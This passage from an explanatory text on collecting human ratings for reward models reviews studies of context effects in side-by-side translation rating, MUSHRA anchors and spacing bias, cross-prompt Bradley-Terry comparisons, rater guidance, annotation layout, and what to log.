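Timing may account for part of the gain, because the raters had marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024. Consistency also rose between translations that were never shown together, by about 20 percentage points for Chinese–English and 18 for English–German, roughly half the gain for translations that were. Raters could have become more consistent with practice, or they could have learned what to look for from the side-by-side task.

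Raters also marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English when they saw two translations side by side. A check of 50 segments from one system showed that they had missed many of these errors when they saw the translations one at a time. A rater who sees two translations that differ on a fact has a reason to check the original. Context made the ratings more accurate here, so a developer who removed all of it would also lose some useful information.

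Raters favoured the same system in all three tasks for nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, only the choosing task gave a different result, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4's German translations got almost the same standardised score whichever of two other systems they were shown beside, −0.29 with one and −0.31 with the other. This is only weak evidence against a context effect, because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

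Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, also report that raters did better when they saw translations side by side. Their raters were bilingual but had no formal training in translation. Working side by side, they found 39.3% of the errors that experts had marked in English–Russian translations, compared with 31.8% when they saw one translation at a time. The experts had also worked side by side, which may have favoured raters who used the same format. A separate test used language-model raters, so it is not evidence about people. Showing these models two translations at once generally improved their rankings but made them miss more errors.

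*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one, two, three or four translations on the screen. The translations came from nine machine systems and one human translator. Each rater saw all the translations of a document in only one of these formats. The last two columns are calculated from the average scores of these ten sources.

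| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average difference between two raters' scores | Average score | Gap between best and worst source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 72.9 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 76.9 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 76.8 | 16.5 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the best agreement between raters. The ranking of the translation sources stayed similar, though the human translator rose from fifth place to third when raters saw three or four translations at once.

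The level of the scores changed more. All ten sources scored higher when their translations were shown alongside others than when shown alone, by about 4 to 7 points on average. The gap between the best and the worst also narrowed, whereas simple contrast between neighbours would have widened it. Raters marked fewer errors when they had more than one translation to read, which may explain the higher scores. They may have read less carefully or marked fewer harmless phrases as errors, but it is hard to say which without an independent list of the errors. The change in level matters little when the goal is to rank systems, but a reward model trained with squared error on a mixture of these formats would learn it as if it were a difference in quality.

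The researchers also checked whether a translation's score depended on the quality of the other translations on the same screen. Scores were consistently lower when one of the others was stronger, but only by a very small amount. Range-frequency theory predicts lower scores in this case, but the effect was much smaller than the reversal between the weak and strong sets in the constructed example.

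The design may have kept the effect small. Every rater scored all the translations of a document on successive screens and could go back to change earlier scores, so all raters saw much the same full set, and only which translations shared a screen varied. No rater spent a session on only the weakest or only the strongest systems, where a shift in standards would be most likely to appear.

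## Reference items, instructions and rater training

WMT's organisers gave every rater some of the same sentences so they could measure each rater's severity afterwards. Audio engineers go further and put reference items into every set, which gives listeners fixed points to judge by while rating.

### How a MUSHRA test works

MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchors", is a standard method for judging audio codecs and other systems that degrade sound noticeably but not severely. A listener switches between several versions of one recording on a single screen and scores each from 0 ("bad") to 100 ("excellent"). One version, the hidden reference, is an unmarked copy of the original. Two others are anchors, copies from which the experimenter has removed all frequencies above 3.5 kHz (the low anchor) or 7 kHz (the mid anchor).

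The hidden original helps catch careless listeners. In *ODAQ*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the original, both anchors and five processed versions on each screen. They dropped 2 of their 28 listeners for scoring the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of screens.

Two laboratories ran the test, and listeners in the United States scored the anchors about 6 to 12 points higher than listeners in Germany, although both groups heard the same sets. Torcoli and colleagues suggest that the groups may have understood the quality labels differently. But for one type of distortion the two laboratories' averages matched almost perfectly, so subtracting a constant from all the American scores would have corrected some but introduced an error into those for that distortion.

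### Scores that moved while the reference items stayed fixed

Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007), in *Potential Biases in MUSHRA Listening Tests*, tested whether reference items keep scores stable when the other samples change. The reference items did so only partly. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, scores depended on whether the set contained more good or more poor samples, even with the same anchors. Scores shifted by up to 22% of the scale when the researchers changed the spacing of the samples, and by up to 13% when they changed the range.

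Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, repeated the spacing test with 120 people who had never taken a listening test. Each person rated one of two sets of 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording. The versions differed only in how much of the high frequencies a filter had removed. Six versions, including the original and the two anchors, appeared in both sets. The other five were all better than the mid anchor in one set and all worse in the other.

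The mid anchor scored 27.3 points higher in the set with mostly poor versions, about as much as the range-frequency formula predicts. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the mid anchor's range value did not change. But it ranked third from the bottom in the mostly good set and eighth from the bottom in the mostly poor set, which raised its frequency value from 0.2 to 0.7. With w = 0.5, that increase adds 25 points to the predicted score. The observed shift may be slightly too high because it was the largest among the shared versions.

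Zieliński had suspected that the row of sliders on the screen contributed to the shift, since people might spread them out just because a cluster looks wrong. Half of the listeners therefore used a single slider that showed one score at a time. This did not reduce the shift and may have made it slightly larger.

Experience may reduce these shifts a little. The largest shifts in two earlier tests with experienced listeners were 22 and 17 points, though those tests may have differed in other ways. Written labels on the scale seem to matter less than the other samples. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 untrained listeners with and without labels, and report that uneven spacing of the samples distorted the scale more than labels did.

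### Two reference items in the weak and strong sets

The weak and strong sets from the constructed example show why fixed endpoints are not enough. Suppose a developer adds a terrible answer worth 0 and a superb one worth 12 to both sets. Answer A, worth 6, then has a range value of 6/12, or 0.5, in either set. But its frequency value is 0.67 in the weak set, where it ranks above four of the other six answers, and 0.17 in the strong set, where it ranks above only one.

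| Answer | Weak set | Strong set | Weak set with reference items | Strong set with reference items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (worth 6) | 5.65 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| B (worth 7) | 7.00 | 2.50 | 5.25 | 3.75 |

The reference items reduce the shift in A's rating from 4.65 points to 1.5. They remove the range effect but leave a frequency effect, and A from the weak set still scores 0.75 points higher than B from the strong set.

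A developer who checked only the two reference items would not notice the problem. Those items are the worst and best answers in both sets, so the formula always gives them 1 and 7. A reference item in the middle of the scale would reveal the shift, as the mid anchor did in Zieliński's test.

Correcting the shift could also help. A and B each lose exactly 1.5 points in the strong set, so adding 1.5 to their strong-set ratings puts B back above A. But the same correction would raise the answer worth 10 from 6.0 to 7.5, which is off the scale. The right correction shrinks to zero at both ends of the scale, so estimating it takes several reference items spread over the whole range.

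More reference items can also reduce the shift by making the ranks in the two sets more alike. For instance, adding answers worth 6.3 and 6.6 to both sets gives A a rating of 4.0 in the weak set and B a rating of 4.25 in the strong set. This works so well because the new answers lie between A and B, but a developer rarely knows in advance where on the quality scale the close decisions will be.

Reference items are harder to make for text than for sound. A filter produces a similar anchor from any recording, but someone has to write or choose a poor answer and an excellent one for each text prompt, and the quality of these answers will vary. *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener* (Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky, 2015) found that when an anchor's quality changed, expert listeners shifted their scale by up to 60% of the change. At that rate, if one prompt's poor answer were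 10 points better than another's, the scores of the first prompt's other answers could move by as much as 6 points.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Reference items for one prompt do not connect its scores to those for another. Bradley-Terry comparisons within a prompt don't either, because adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons between prompts determine the difference between their constants. If raters prefer a certain cooking answer to a certain programming answer 73% of the time, the cooking answer's Bradley-Terry score has to be 1 point higher. If every prompt had its own unknown constant, linking 1,000 prompts would take at least 999 comparisons between prompts, and more in practice because individual choices are noisy.

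*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, raters' choices are at least as accurate on average when they compare answers to different prompts as when they compare answers to the same prompt. The proof assumes that a rater's chance of choosing the better answer depends only on the difference in value between the two answers, and rises with that difference at a decreasing rate. It also assumes that the values of answers to a prompt have a symmetric distribution with one peak, whose shape is the same for every prompt, though its centre and width may differ.

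The result follows because answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in value. Suppose values within each prompt and the averages across prompts both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. Two answers then differ by 1.13 points on average if they share a prompt, and by 2.52 if they don't. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the better answer about 73% of the time within a prompt and 84% across prompts.

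Comparisons across prompts that are easier to judge are not always more useful, because many may mainly show which prompt was easier to answer, while a developer usually wants to know which answer to the same prompt is better. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found, in simulations where each reward model picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt, that models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The gain was large when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, and mostly disappeared when each of those pairs contained the best and worst of ten answers.

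But the raters in these simulations were reward models. They scored each answer separately, so comparing a recipe with a computer program was no harder than comparing two recipes. People may find it much harder, because they have to understand two requests and decide what counts as equally good in each. This would break the assumption that accuracy depends only on the difference in value between the answers.

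People can compare answers to different prompts, at least for similar tasks. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers which of two answers was a better response to its own prompt. Two workers agreed on 68.8% of comparisons between assistant answers to different prompts and 70.1% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. For summaries, agreement fell from 69% for the same text to 62% for different texts, perhaps because workers had to keep two texts in mind.

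The workers could have agreed without using a common scale. They may have first judged each answer against others of its own kind, as people seemed to do with dots and circles. A rater who did this might prefer a cooking answer that was good for a weak batch to a programming answer that was average for a strong batch. The comparison would then include the same context effect that the link was supposed to correct.

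### Leading raters to judge by a chosen rule

Developers can also try to change how people judge so that their choices fit the preference model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in a delivery game. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

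"Better" can mean at least two things here. Under the partial-return rule, the better path has the higher score so far. Under the regret rule, the better path gives up less of the best possible final score. Suppose the first path collects a coin but ends five moves from the destination, and the second collects nothing but ends one move away. Their scores so far are −2 and −3, so the first is better under partial return. The best final scores still possible are 43 and 46, so the second is better under regret.

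The researchers tried showing people each path's score or regret, training them to apply one of the rules, and changing only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". A follow-up trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a new game set in space. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

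| Method | Rule | Control group | Guided group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
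| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers shows how far people can be led, but a developer couldn't do this in practice without already knowing the reward function. Training is practical and had a clear effect in the original game. Changing the wording had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. People already leaned towards regret without guidance, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that learning both the regret rule and a second game tired people out.

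The groups were small except in the first experiment, which had 39 to 43 people per group. The training groups had 10 people each and the wording groups had 9. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. The significance tests treated each choice as independent, although one person made up to 50 of them, so the smaller effects are less certain than the p-values suggest.

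To test whether the guidance improved learning, the researchers trained reward models on the raters' choices and counted how often the resulting behaviour was nearly optimal. Displaying the numbers helped with both rules at almost every dataset size. So did changing the wording, even though the regret wording had not measurably changed people's choices. Training the raters helped with regret, but the results were poor with partial return.

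This is probably because a constant can cancel out of these comparisons too. If a model adds 2 points to the reward for every move, two three-move paths both gain 6 and the preference between them stays the same. The error shows only when one path ends early by reaching the destination, and the dataset had too few such pairs. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial ones. So even judgements that closely follow the assumed rule can produce a bad reward model if the raters saw the wrong pairs.

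### Clarifying the question or imposing an answer

Guidance clarifies a question when raters would endorse the rule once they understood it. People trained on the regret rule rated their agreement with it 6.3 out of 7 on average, so the training mostly helped them apply a standard they accepted. People trained on partial return averaged only 4.2, so many of their choices probably reflected the rule they had been taught rather than their own view of which path was better.

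That can still be legitimate if the developer wants the rule's answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. A rater who compares outcomes and one who compares decisions can both be right, so the developer has to say which comparison they want. The same ambiguity arises when a chatbot guesses a correct answer for bad reasons.

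Instructions to raters are riskier when their only purpose is to make the data fit the model. A developer could tell raters to ignore a third answer on the screen, and their choices might then come closer to satisfying the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This would be an improvement if the third answer had only distracted them, but if it had revealed a factual error in one of the others, the instruction would make them ignore a good reason to change their minds. The Bradley-Terry model would fit better in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from the fit alone which had happened.

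Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not vary the other paths that people saw, so their results do not show that training reduces context effects. The MUSHRA evidence is not encouraging, because listeners spread their scores even when the instructions told them to follow the labels. A developer could test rater training by having trained and untrained people score the same answer among weak answers and among strong ones. If the trained raters' scores shifted less, asking them how often they disagreed with the rule would help show whether they had set aside their own judgement to follow it.

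### One screen or two

The layout of a labelling task can change raters' answers even when nobody chose it for that purpose. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to one of five layouts and had them label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
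| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all the worker's tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all the worker's tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers applied both labels least often when the two appeared on one screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels together may have made them draw a sharper distinction. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, partly because they never reversed the order of the boxes.

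They then trained a separate set of BERT language models on the labels from each layout. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, the models trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2–80.2% for models trained on the other layouts. The one-screen models' predictions about offensive language also differed more from those of the other four groups than those four groups' predictions differed from one another.

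Models did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels. This suggests that they had not just learned patterns specific to each layout, and that some of the differences came from the quality of the labels. The study doesn't identify a best layout. It concerns the arrangement of questions rather than the influence of other items, so layout is a separate source of variation that a developer could mistake for a context effect. If a developer changed the screen halfway through a project, just as a stronger system arrived, the layout and context effects would be impossible to tell apart.

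### What to record

Kern and colleagues call for better documentation of how people's labels are collected. For reward-model data, the record should include enough detail to reconstruct what the rater saw, which isn't possible from just a prompt and two answers marked "chosen" and "rejected".

| Record | What a developer can check with it |
| --- | --- |
| Every answer on the screen, including reference items, and its position | Whether other answers or the layout affected the judgement |
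| Session, time and order of items | Whether standards drifted or the previous item mattered |
| A lasting, anonymous code for each rater | Severity, and what the rater had judged in earlier sessions |
| The system and version that wrote each answer | Whether some answers appeared mainly in weak or strong company |
| Question wording, scale, screen design and training material, with dates | Whether a change in scores followed a change in procedure |
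| Original scores, ties and rejected judgements | Whether later cleaning removed real differences |

Knowing which system wrote each answer matters most in projects that use many systems. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used answers from 17 models, and the two answers to each prompt always came from different models. A middling model's answers could therefore be compared with a strong model's on one prompt and a weak model's on the next. Raters don't need to see the systems' names, but anyone who later analyses their judgements does.

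If a new system and new raters arrive together, the developer cannot separate the effects of answer quality, rater severity and context, even with a complete log. Besides random order and careful assignment, the developer needs to collect ratings of some of the same answers, unchanged, before and after the change, with some of the same raters both times.
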